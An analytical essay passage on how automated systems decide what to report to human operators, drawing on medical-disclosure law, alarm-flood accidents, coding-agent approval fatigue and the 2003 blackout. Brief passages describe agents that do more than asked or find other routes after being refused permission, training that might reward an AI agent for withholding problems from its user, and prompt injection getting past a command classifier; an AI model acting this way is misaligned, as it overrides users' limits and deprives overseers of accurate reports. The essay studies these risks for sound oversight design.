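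In the United States, the D.C. Circuit had already taken the opposite view in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which tied disclosure to the needs of a reasonable patient. Judge Robinson wrote that the answer may seem clear to the physician, but the choice is the patient's "prerogative" (quoted in Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Canterbury v Spence*). The UK Supreme Court moved the same way in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A risk is now material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

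The judges in *Montgomery* separated two questions that Lord Diplock had treated as one. Saying what the risks of an operation are takes medical skill, but whether to mention them depends on the patient's right to decide, and she may decide for reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. A percentage alone can't show whether a risk is material. In an Australian case the judges cite, a risk of blindness in one eye mattered more than usual because the patient was already blind in the other. They also rejected the idea that a doctor may wait for questions, because the patients who know least, and so most need information, are the least able to ask for it. A system at level 8 of the automation scale has the same problem, because it informs the human only if she asks. The request reading avoids it because it depends on what she would want if she knew the information existed.

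Doctors don't have to tell patients everything. The UK Supreme Court said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform a patient by "bombarding" her with technical information she can't reasonably be expected to grasp. She may also choose not to hear about the risks, and a doctor may withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm her health. But a doctor may not use that exception to stop her from making a choice that he thinks is bad for her.

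In the later case of *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that professional practice determines which alternative treatments are reasonable. A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient who had chest pains because, in her professional judgement, they weren't appropriate. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that a doctor still can't mention only the options she prefers. However, she doesn't have to mention an option she has ruled out if a responsible body of medical opinion would support ruling it out.

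### Whether the same standards suit machines

In all these fields, whoever holds the information first decides what to disclose. A court can later judge that decision by what the receiver wished to know or would reasonably have thought important, except for the step that *McCulloch* leaves to doctors. Some of the reasons for putting the receiver's view first apply more strongly to automated systems than others do.

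A patient has the right to decide because the treatment is done to her own body, but an operator has no comparable claim over a refinery. Her authority comes from the company, which could give more of the decisions to the control system. But as long as the company relies on her to catch the system's mistakes, it has good reason to let her needs set the standard. It also has reason to limit her freedom to refuse information, because an operator who turns off a class of reports may endanger everyone on the site, whereas a patient who declines to hear about a risk mostly endangers herself. DeMott describes a similar limit on company directors, whose own duties restrict how far they can shield themselves from what senior officers know.

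The argument from private circumstances applies almost unchanged to control systems. Just as a doctor may not know what a patient values, a control system may have no data on the operator's plan to take a pump out of service at ten o'clock. It will then give too little weight to a report of a small fault in the backup pump. The operator can reduce the problem by entering her plans or stating in advance what she wants to hear about, much as a principal can instruct an agent.

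Courts are wary of managers partly because managers may gain from leaving something out. A simple pump controller gains nothing by hiding a fault, but its supplier might, if customers prefer systems that raise few alarms. Training could also reward a learned model for short reports that mention few problems. Either case gives the same reason as in *TSC* to resolve doubts in the receiver's favour.

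The Airbus rule that holds back minor warnings during take-off is similar to the exception for harmful disclosures. The limit on that exception is also worth keeping. A system might reasonably delay a chime that could startle a pilot, but it should not hide a fault to keep the pilot from turning off the autopilot.

*McCulloch* points to the hardest problem, which is that the test from *Montgomery* doesn't protect the operator when the system has the facts wrong. A system could correctly judge that this particular operator would attach no significance to a 0.1% chance of a leak, and so stay silent, when the true chance is 5%. Human professionals face outside checks here. A doctor's view of which treatments are reasonable must be supported by responsible medical opinion, and section 8.11 covers what an agent should have known as well as what the agent did know. Courts apply these checks afterwards,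 with the help of other evidence, whereas the control system has only its own estimate when it decides whether to report the leak.

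## Limited attention and the case for letting the system choose

In the example of the leaking line, each report carried a fixed penalty of 0.2 for the attention it took from the operator. That is reasonable on a quiet shift. When alarms arrive every few seconds, though, reading one means missing another, so the penalty for an unimportant report can be as large as the value of the important one it displaces.

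The argument for giving the system wide discretion is that operators have limited attention, so unimportant reports hide important ones. The system has every reading and can sort them faster than any person, so, on this view, it should decide which ones reach the operator. Accidents support the claim about attention. There is less evidence than one might expect that removing reports helps, and whether the system is the best judge depends on what it has to judge.

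### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. The operators didn't realise this and cut back the emergency cooling, which turned a minor fault into the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

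Suppressing the lesser alarms would probably have helped the operators, but it would not have shown them the valve's position. According to the President's Commission, the indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. A program that ranked alarms by importance, and took that signal as evidence that the valve was closed, could have given a low rank to any alarm that pointed to a leak.

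The operators also had to interpret the readings themselves. The control room displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but nothing indicated directly that together they meant the water was turning to steam. A computer could have worked that out from the two readings. In this respect, the accident is a better argument for having machines analyse more than for having them report less.

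The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 injured 26 people. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The executive's investigation found that in the last 11 minutes two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The investigators thought the refinery had too many alarms and had prioritised them poorly. Here too the display was wrong about a valve, showing it as open when it was shut.

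In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published alarm benchmarks in its Publication 191. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives them as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the benchmark for an upset. Ordinary plants also miss the benchmark for steady operation. Honeywell (2005), a supplier of control systems, cited a survey that found an average of about five alarms every ten minutes, and wanted confirmation that sites could meet the benchmarks at all.

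The IChemE Safety Centre, part of a professional body for chemical engineers, defines an *alarm flood* as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage, and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. Such figures are rules of thumb, because ten alarms that call for the same action may be easier to handle than three that call for conflicting actions.

### Why most alarms can be false

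Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare enough. Suppose a system checks its equipment repeatedly, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault. The detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it would on average catch 99 of the 100 real faults and raise 1,998 false alarms, so about 95% of its alarms would be false.

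| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about one in 21. As a formula:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.047$$

Such an alarm still raises the chance of a fault from one in 1,000 to one in 21. But if each check takes the operator three minutes, she spends about an hour on false alarms for every real fault she finds. A more sensitive detector would barely help, because this one already catches 99 of every 100 faults. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would make about one in three alarms real.

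Suppose a second program screens the alarms and removes 90% of the false ones, but also 5% of the real ones. The operator then sees about 294 alarms instead of 2,097, and nearly a third of them are real. But she never sees five of the faults that the detector caught.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what she was doing with the unscreened alarms. Let *r*₀ be the share of real alarms she acts on without the screen, *r*₁ the share of those she sees that she acts on with it, and *k* the share of real alarms that the screen lets through. She catches more faults with the screen if

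$$k\,r_1 > r_0$$

In the example, *k* is 0.95. If she acts on every alarm with or without the screen, she catches five fewer faults with it. If false alarms have led her to act on only half of the alarms, and the screen gets her to act on all those it shows her, she catches 94 faults instead of about 50. In formal models, too, a summary can serve an error-prone reader better than the full data. But the inequality counts all faults equally, and a screen that lost the five worst would be a bad choice even for a tired operator.

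The argument for screening therefore works only if *r*₀ is low because of the unimportant alarms, and this is harder to show than it seems from the accidents. Removing unimportant alarms both reduces the number that arrive per minute and raises the share that matter. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues varied these two things separately in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. They asked 45 volunteers to classify messages on a scrolling list while comparing pairs of rotated figures. The messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 per cent were targets. People did worse at one message a second than at the slower speeds, but the share of targets made no significant difference.

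Each group had five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the share of irrelevant messages. The volunteers also had to classify every message, whereas an operator can stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. The result is stronger evidence for spreading alarms out than for removing irrelevant ones, though in a real flood of alarms the operator may not be able to wait for delayed ones.

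Stanton and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of alarm reduction and found discouraging results. In a 1989 study, operators using a new display with 80% fewer alarms took more control actions and needed more time to bring the plant under control. Stanton and colleagues suggest that seemingly redundant alarms help operators follow what the plant is doing, and that without them operators have to search for the same information. But the new display also used different colour coding, so the reduction in alarms may not have caused the worse performance.

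### What nuclear operators did with fewer alarms

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, published in 2000, tried to avoid that problem by varying one feature at a time. Six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in a full simulator at Halden in Norway. Each crew completed 16 trials, using each of eight alarm designs in one simple and one complex scenario.

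The designs differed in whether they displayed alarms on fixed tiles that light up, on a smaller set of tiles with a message list, or within diagrams of the plant. They also differed in how many alarms they removed. Removing nuisance alarms, such as those that don't apply in the plant's current mode, cut the number by about half. Removing both nuisance and redundant alarms cut it by about three-quarters. The removed alarms went either to a list that operators had to call up (suppression) or to a separate screen for low-priority alarms.

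All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, even with no reduction. The index of the plant's condition did not differ significantly between designs. Workload and the crews' task scores showed a few modest differences, which mostly depended on the scenario's complexity.

Six crews are too few to show that alarm reduction has no effect, but the researchers believed that the differences really were small, and they had a plausible explanation. All the designs were good, the simulator offered plenty of other information, and many operators switched from the message list to the tiles when the list grew long. A crew with a poor display and few other sources of information, as at Three Mile Island, would have had fewer alternatives.

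The operators' preferences were much stronger than the differences in their performance. Ten of the 12 ranked the greatest reduction first, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. Ten preferred suppression to the separate low-priority screen, which they thought might distract someone or lead a hurried colleague to read the wrong list. They did not identify any important information that the processing had removed.

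Even so, they did not want the system to remove alarms completely. After a reactor shuts down, operators use many minor alarms to check that everything expected has happened. One operator said he favoured the maximum reduction only on the assumption that the logic was 100 per cent correct. The study didn't test complete removal, so it can't show how much harm that would do.

An operator's limited attention can justify keeping an alarm off the main screen, but not deleting it altogether, because a log entry takes up none of her attention until she opens the log. Deleting the alarm would need some other reason, such as privacy or the cost of storage.

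### Approval fatigue

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request tells the user what the agent wants to do and asks for approval, and a session can produce hundreds of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes the result in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

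Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a newer figure of 97%. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the software blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that decides whether each command may run, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall. The testers' *r*₀ was therefore very low and fell further as they saw more prompts.

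Anthropic was testing its own product, and a catch rate doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier also stops. Still, the gap is so wide that only a serious flaw in the test could reverse it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that automatic review beats constant requests for approval, but notes that it still misses 11%, or 116 commands in this test. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An attacker can keep trying until something gets through, so an average catch rate may be a poor guide to the risk.

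Smaller independent studies describe the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than growing trust.

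Better prompts might prevent some of this. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual commands. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with, and because rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision. But some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 a prompt had shown the user a command but not its effects on the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

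Some companies have responded by letting an automated system decide which questions go to a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving company, that sent each action an agent proposed to a small model. The model approved the routine 90 per cent and passed anything sensitive to a human reviewer. Claude Code also uses a classifier, but its agent goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

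### A spacecraft and a fleet of cars

NASA tried giving a machine discretion over its reports in the beacon experiment on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998 to test new technology. Mission teams normally collect a spacecraft's data through large antennas that many missions share, then look through it themselves. In the experiment, onboard software assessed the probe's condition and chose one of four radio tones to tell the ground team how urgently it needed attention.

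| Signal | What it meant for the ground team |
|---|---|
| Green | All is well, with no need to collect engineering data |
| Orange | Something interesting but not urgent has happened; make contact when convenient |
| Yellow | Make contact within a certain time, or the probe's condition may worsen or data may be lost |
| Red | An emergency the probe can't fix by itself; make contact at once |
| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna isn't pointing at Earth, or a fault has prevented the tone |

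The probe decided how urgent its situation was, but it had a separate tone for "all is well", so a missing tone gave the ground team a reason to investigate. The software also prepared summaries of the engineering data for the team to collect when they made contact. This arrangement is much closer to bounded than to wide discretion. It also matches later advice for nuclear plants in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) that automation should grade its messages by importance so that they don't intrude too much.

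The weakness of this arrangement is that if the software mistook a faulty probe for a healthy one, it would send the green tone, and the team would have no particular reason to look further. The arrangement suits a long, quiet cruise, when most faults develop slowly and an occasional full download can catch what the software has missed.

Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite problem, because they requested too much attention at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

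A rule for when a system should ask people for help can work well for years and then fail within an hour, because it usually assumes that requests arrive independently. Suppose ten staff handle requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 20 a minute. At five requests a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog reaches 400 after ten minutes, and the next car to ask will wait 20 minutes. The same problem occurs with alarms when one broken pump sets off fifty of them.

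Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was younger. Its remedy for such backlogs was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively and request confirmation less often, rather than to have people answer more requests. This makes sense if the cars were mostly requesting confirmation in situations they could already handle, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they were. The risk is that the confirmations also guarded against errors by the cars. A power cut puts every car in the same unusual situation, so if the software handles dark signals badly, many cars may make the same error on the same evening.

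### Would better rules be enough?

An engineer could accept all of this and still not want the machine to choose. In the Finnish crews' simulator, people had written every rule that removed an alarm, and those rules cut the number of alarms by three-quarters without removing any the operators felt they needed. The HSE says that every alarm should be useful and have a defined response, which would let a plant remove many alarms before anyone needs to rank them. A 1983 study cited by Stanton and colleagues found that operators acted on only 7% of alarms, though some of the others may still have given them useful information. Stanton and colleagues would also rather define alarms properly at the start than block them once they have gone off.

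Better rules can also help users of AI agents. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that lets a user approve a class of actions within limits she sets, such as sending email only to addresses at her own company. Participants chose these limited permissions 46.3% of the time, about three and a half times as often as with ordinary prompts. The tool can then skip questions that the user's rule has already answered. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* instead proposes helping people stay alert through deliberate pauses at important points, training in how to recognise fatigue, and rotating reviewers.

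One objection to suppressing alarms by rule is that a rule can only draw distinctions its writers thought of. The President's Commission suggested that the designers at Three Mile Island may have concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and neglected small leaks that develop slowly. If the same people had written rules for suppressing alarms, those rules might well have hidden the alarms that mattered most in a small leak.

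This problem comes up every day with agents because, in Foster's terms, they work out their course of action as they go. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained of agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked, and an agent that is refused permission may look for another way to get the same result. A rule about which folders an agent may open can't determine whether an action is what the user asked for. A person or a system has to compare the action with the request, and the user may no longer be reading the prompts.

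This reply works for agents, but it is weaker for accidents like Three Mile Island. A model learns what matters from past cases, so it may do no better than a rule when a fault is new to both it and its designers. Machine judgement is most useful where cases are too varied to list but common enough to test it on. Anthropic tested its classifier on 1,053 dangerous commands, and a Swedish breast-screening trial used software to help decide which mammograms needed a second reader. There have been too few reactor accidents to test an alarm filter in the same way. Refinery and reactor engineers can also list most of their alarms in advance, so they need machine judgement less than users of coding agents do.

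## The case for strict reporting

Supporters of strict reporting can accept that operators have limited attention and still object to letting a system choose what operators are told. Their argument has four premises. The right to decide is of little use without information. A system that has misread a situation will probably also misjudge whether to report it. Automation that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it can no longer compensate. And if a system is free not to report, operators will find it hard to tell what its silence means. All four premises are open to dispute, and the two accidents that best illustrate them did not involve a machine deciding what to report.

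### The right to decide and the power to decide

The refinery operator may overrule the control system whenever she likes, but she will do so only if she knows of something to overrule. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often have little real authority.

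In Aghion and Tirole's economic model, a principal and her subordinate choose a project. The principal gains *B* from the project that suits her best. The subordinate has a favourite of his own, which gives her *αB* on average, where *α* is a number up to 1 that measures how well his favourite suits her. She finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and he does with probability *e*. If she finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only he does, she accepts his proposal, because a project chosen blindly could turn out much worse. If neither does, they do nothing. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, her expected gain is:

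$$E B + (1 - E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

Suppose *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.6. If the principal is informed 80% of the time, the subordinate's choice prevails in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, and she gains 0.91*B*. If she has the same right to overrule him but is informed only 20% of the time, his choice prevails in 72% of cases and her gain falls to 0.63*B*.

Aghion and Tirole identify overload as one cause of this loss of control. A principal with too many activities has little time to learn about each, so she approves many projects that are not the best for her. Urgency has a similar effect, because she is more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory check when she has less time. A system that delays a report until just before the operator must act therefore leaves her with formal authority but little real control over the decision.

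The model also covers whether the subordinate shares information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate. If she then picks her own favourite option, he gets a fraction *β* of the benefit he would get from his. He gains from telling her only if *β* is greater than *e*, his own chance of being informed. With *e* at 0.9, he would speak up if *β* were 0.95 but not if it were 0.5. In the model, no contract can make him pass the information on, which is what a strict reporting rule is meant to do. A simple pump controller has no interests to protect, but training that rewards an AI agent for finishing tasks without interruption could lead it to withhold information in a similar way.

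The same model, however, also provides an argument for keeping the principal less informed. A subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so *e* tends to rise as *E* falls. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-designed organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere. The principal can benefit from knowing less if she and her subordinate want nearly the same thing. With *α* at 0.95, a principal who is informed 20% of the time and has a subordinate who is always informed gains 0.96*B*. If she is informed 80% of the time but this discourages him so much that *e* drops to 0.5, she gains less than 0.90*B*.

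This reasoning applies poorly to most automated systems. A pressure controller reads its sensors equally often whether or not the operator is likely to overrule it. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish their model from cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and closer monitoring simply improves behaviour. Much safety supervision is of that kind, because limits such as a vessel's maximum pressure are known in advance. An AI agent may get less done if its user keeps interrupting it, but the user can know more without interrupting more.

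Supporters of strict reporting have a harder time answering the finding about overload. An operator who receives a thousand reports she has no time to read is as uninformed as before. The premise shows that she needs information she can use, but not that she has a right to receive every report as it happens.

What operators are told also affects who should take the blame. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability for damage should reflect real authority, so that directors with few activities to oversee would be liable for more than those with many. By the same reasoning, an operator who never received a report should carry less of the blame than the company that allowed the system to withhold it.

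### When one error spoils both the decision and the report

Suppose a control system handles 10,000 events in a year and misjudges 100 of them. The operator has time to review 1,000. The system could pick those at random or show her the 1,000 it is least certain about.

| How the system picks 1,000 events | Errors shown | Errors withheld |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 10 | About 90 |
| By doubt, if it doubts 80% of its errors | 80 | 20 |
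| By doubt, if it doubts 10% of its errors | 10 | 90 |
| By doubt, if it doubts 5% of its errors | 5 | 95 |

Reporting the decisions a system doubts is much better than reporting a random selection if the system usually has doubts when it is wrong. But if it doubts fewer than 10% of its errors, the operator would learn more from a random selection. That can happen when most errors come from a wrong explanation that fits the readings well. The system that mistook a leak for sensor drift left the line open and did not alert the operator, both because of that mistake. These errors are *correlated*, meaning they tend to occur together.

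Correlated errors also mislead the operator about how good the system is. If the system flags only 5% of its errors as doubtful, she finds five mistakes in the 1,000 events she reviews, an error rate of 0.5%. The rate is more than twice as high among the 9,000 events she doesn't see. A better system that made only six errors in the year and flagged five of them would also leave her five mistakes to find. She can't tell the two systems apart from their reports, so somebody has to check a sample of the events the system withheld.

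A separate monitor, rather than the system that makes the decisions, could look for signs of trouble and decide what to report. This works well for problems that somebody has foreseen. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote that any competent computer scientist could program a check for one particular fault, such as an unusual loss of fuel. He thought that recognising unusual conditions in general was much harder, because it would require "a monitoring of its own monitoring abilities".

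Software has improved a great deal since then, but a more capable monitor is not necessarily more independent. A second warning computer on Air France 447, with the same 60-knot rule and the same probes, would have stopped the stall warning at the same moment as the first. If a monitor has its own sensors and catches 80% of errors whether or not the first system detects them, the operator in the example sees about 81 errors instead of five. She may still see only five if the monitor misses the same errors as the first system.

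Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, also questions whether the operator can recognise an error when she sees one. Companies often install a computer because it can consider more variables than a person can, and faster. A person asked to check its decisions as it makes them then has, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task". If a random selection of reports includes ten with errors and the operator recognises only three, the other seven were of little use.

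Bainbridge argues that operators can at best judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable overall. If they must follow the decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if these are not the most efficient. The value of reporting errors therefore depends on how many of them operators can recognise, and a company that wants the benefit of strict reporting has to train its operators to recognise them.

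A system can't report errors it doesn't recognise, so the events it must report have to be defined by signs that don't depend on its judgement, such as two sensors that disagree or a valve that reverses direction within ten seconds. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 events show such a sign, including 60 of the 100 errors. The operator would then receive reports of those 60 errors even if the system rated none of them as doubtful, whereas a random selection of 2,000 events would include about 20 errors. But she would have twice as many reports to read, and the other 40 errors would remain hidden.

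### Compensation that hides a fault

Automatic control corrects deviations, so it also removes the signs of their cause. If a pump is wearing out, the control system can open a valve a little further each week to keep the flow steady. The operator sees a normal flow until the valve is fully open, and then the flow falls. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control, and wanted control systems to monitor the variables they adjust for unusual movements. Bainbridge also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Engineers often list failing gradually as an advantage of people over machines, but Bainbridge considered it a drawback in a machine that somebody has to supervise.

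Norman's main example was China Airlines flight 006. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board when its outer right engine lost power. Thrust from the other three engines tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot counteracted this by turning the control wheel to the left. It could move the ailerons and spoilers on the wings but not the rudder, which is the main means of correcting for a failed engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the flight recorder to reconstruct what happened next, and its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives these values.

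| Time | Control wheel | Angle of the wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left; the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

The wings stayed nearly level for more than a minute while the autopilot used up the rest of its range. The captain was watching the falling airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose more quickly, the aircraft was already rolling onto its side. It rolled all the way round and fell about 31,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The forces tore large pieces from the tail, but the captain regained control below the clouds and landed at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

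Norman imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would have felt the wheel needing more and more pressure, and would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them. On this account, the automation was dangerous because it gave the crew too little feedback about what it was doing.

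The NTSB put more of the responsibility on the captain. It named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew knew that the engine had failed. The procedure in the captain's training manual was to centre the wheel with the rudder and then disconnect the autopilot, and he had more than three minutes to do this. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights of the aircraft, and those crews had coped. The autopilot's corrections were also not strictly hidden, since the wheel in front of the captain turned as it made them.

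But the NTSB also found that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the wheel showed that the situation was getting worse, and pilots don't normally include the wheel when they scan their instruments. Norman agrees that the information was technically available but argues that this was not enough. He describes another flight, on which an autopilot compensated for a large fuel leak in one wing. The crew noticed the turned wheel only after the flight engineer saw the fuel falling in a tank that was not supposed to be in use. When Norman later took part in an informal re-creation of that flight in a simulator, the flight engineer failed to notice the wheel despite having read the report of the original incident.

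A simple rule could have made the autopilot's corrections more obvious. If it had to sound an alert whenever it used half its available range, about 11.5° of wheel, the alert would have come by 10:13:10. The wings were still almost level then, and the captain did not disconnect the autopilot for another 100 seconds. To avoid alerts for every gust, the rule could apply only when a correction lasted ten seconds or more. The autopilot would not have to identify the problem or assess how serious it was.

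It is uncertain whether the captain would have responded. The crew of Air France 447 did not respond to 54 seconds of stall warning, and the Asiana crew missed a mode change on their display. Norman was wary of adding alarms, because each instrument with its own fixed limit adds to the noise. He preferred automation intelligent enough to comment on its work much as a good colleague does, though he admitted that nobody then knew how to build it. That is closer to well-judged discretion than to strict reporting. AI agents can now write such comments easily, but to be useful to a pilot, a comment has to come when the system's own assessment of the situation is wrong. Until a system has shown that it can do this, a fixed limit is the safer choice for any kind of compensation that engineers can foresee.

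### What silence means

Norman's paper describes an accident that involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft approached an airport on Cape Cod too low. The first officer said so several times, but the captain, who was incapacitated and possibly already dead from a heart attack, didn't answer. The captain was also president of the airline and rarely answered such calls, although the regulations required him to, so his silence did not seem strange. The aircraft crashed, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. If the captain had normally answered every call, a single missing answer would have been a warning.

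A computer caused the same kind of confusion before the blackout of 14 August 2003, which left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. At 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, got stuck in an endless loop. The company's operators stopped receiving alarms and didn't know that anything was wrong. From 15:05, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down within about 40 minutes. At 16:05, the loss of a fourth line started a chain of failures that spread too fast to stop.

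NERC, the organisation responsible for the North American grid's reliability rules, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that FirstEnergy had nothing to detect an alarm failure. When two of the company's servers failed, the computer staff restarted them but didn't fully test the alarm software, which was still locked up. They also had no procedure for telling the operators that the alarms had failed.

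The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned to say, correctly, that one of the lines had briefly tripped, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call. Some chart recorders in the control room kept moving their paper while the pens stayed at the last valid reading, falsely indicating that nothing was changing.

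NERC noticed that the absence of alarms could have alerted the operators to the failure. They took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarm software, and on a typical day they would have received scores of routine alarms in that time. Suppose 40 such alarms normally arrive every 90 minutes, at random. The chance of getting none for 15 minutes is then only about 0.13%, so 15 minutes of silence should make an operator suspicious. If a filter lets through only two alarms every 90 minutes, that chance rises to about 72%, and the silence is almost no evidence of a failure. Removing routine alarms may therefore help an operator concentrate while making it harder for her to notice that the alarm system has stopped working.

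The alarm software was only one cause of the blackout. NERC traced the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, including FirstEnergy's failure to keep trees away from its lines and the regional coordinator's poor monitoring tools. A strict reporting rule would not have produced an alarm, because FirstEnergy's software was already supposed to announce the loss of a line and couldn't. The case supports also requiring the system to show that it can still report.

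The value of that can be calculated. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault, the system detects 99% of faults and never raises a false alarm, and there is a 0.5% chance that the reporting channel is dead. If there is a fault, the operator hears nothing when the channel is dead or when it works but the system misses the fault. The probability of that is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.01495. If there is no fault, she always hears nothing. The chance of a fault, given silence, is therefore:

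$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.01495}{0.01 \times 0.01495 + 0.99} \approx 0.0151\%$$

A *heartbeat signal* is a regular message that only confirms the channel still works. If the operator receives it but no fault report, she can rule out a dead channel, and the chance of a fault falls to 0.0101%. If the heartbeat stops and she knows the channel is dead, the lack of a fault report is no longer evidence that all is well, and the chance goes back to 1%.

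| What the operator knows when no alarm sounds | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the channel | 0.0151% |
| The channel works | 0.0101% |
| The channel is dead | 1% |

The fall from 0.0151% to 0.0101% is small. The heartbeat helps most on the rare day when it stops, because the operator then knows that a fault is about 66 times as likely as silence alone would suggest, and can start checking the equipment by other means. Without a heartbeat, she could not recognize such a day. A working channel is also silent nearly all the time, so silence barely changes the 0.5% chance that the channel is dead.

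The calculation assumes that faults don't damage the channel. If a fault also disables the channel one time in five, as a fire might by burning through a cable, the chance of a fault given silence rises to about 0.21%. A heartbeat helps much more in that case, because a working channel is evidence that there is no fire.

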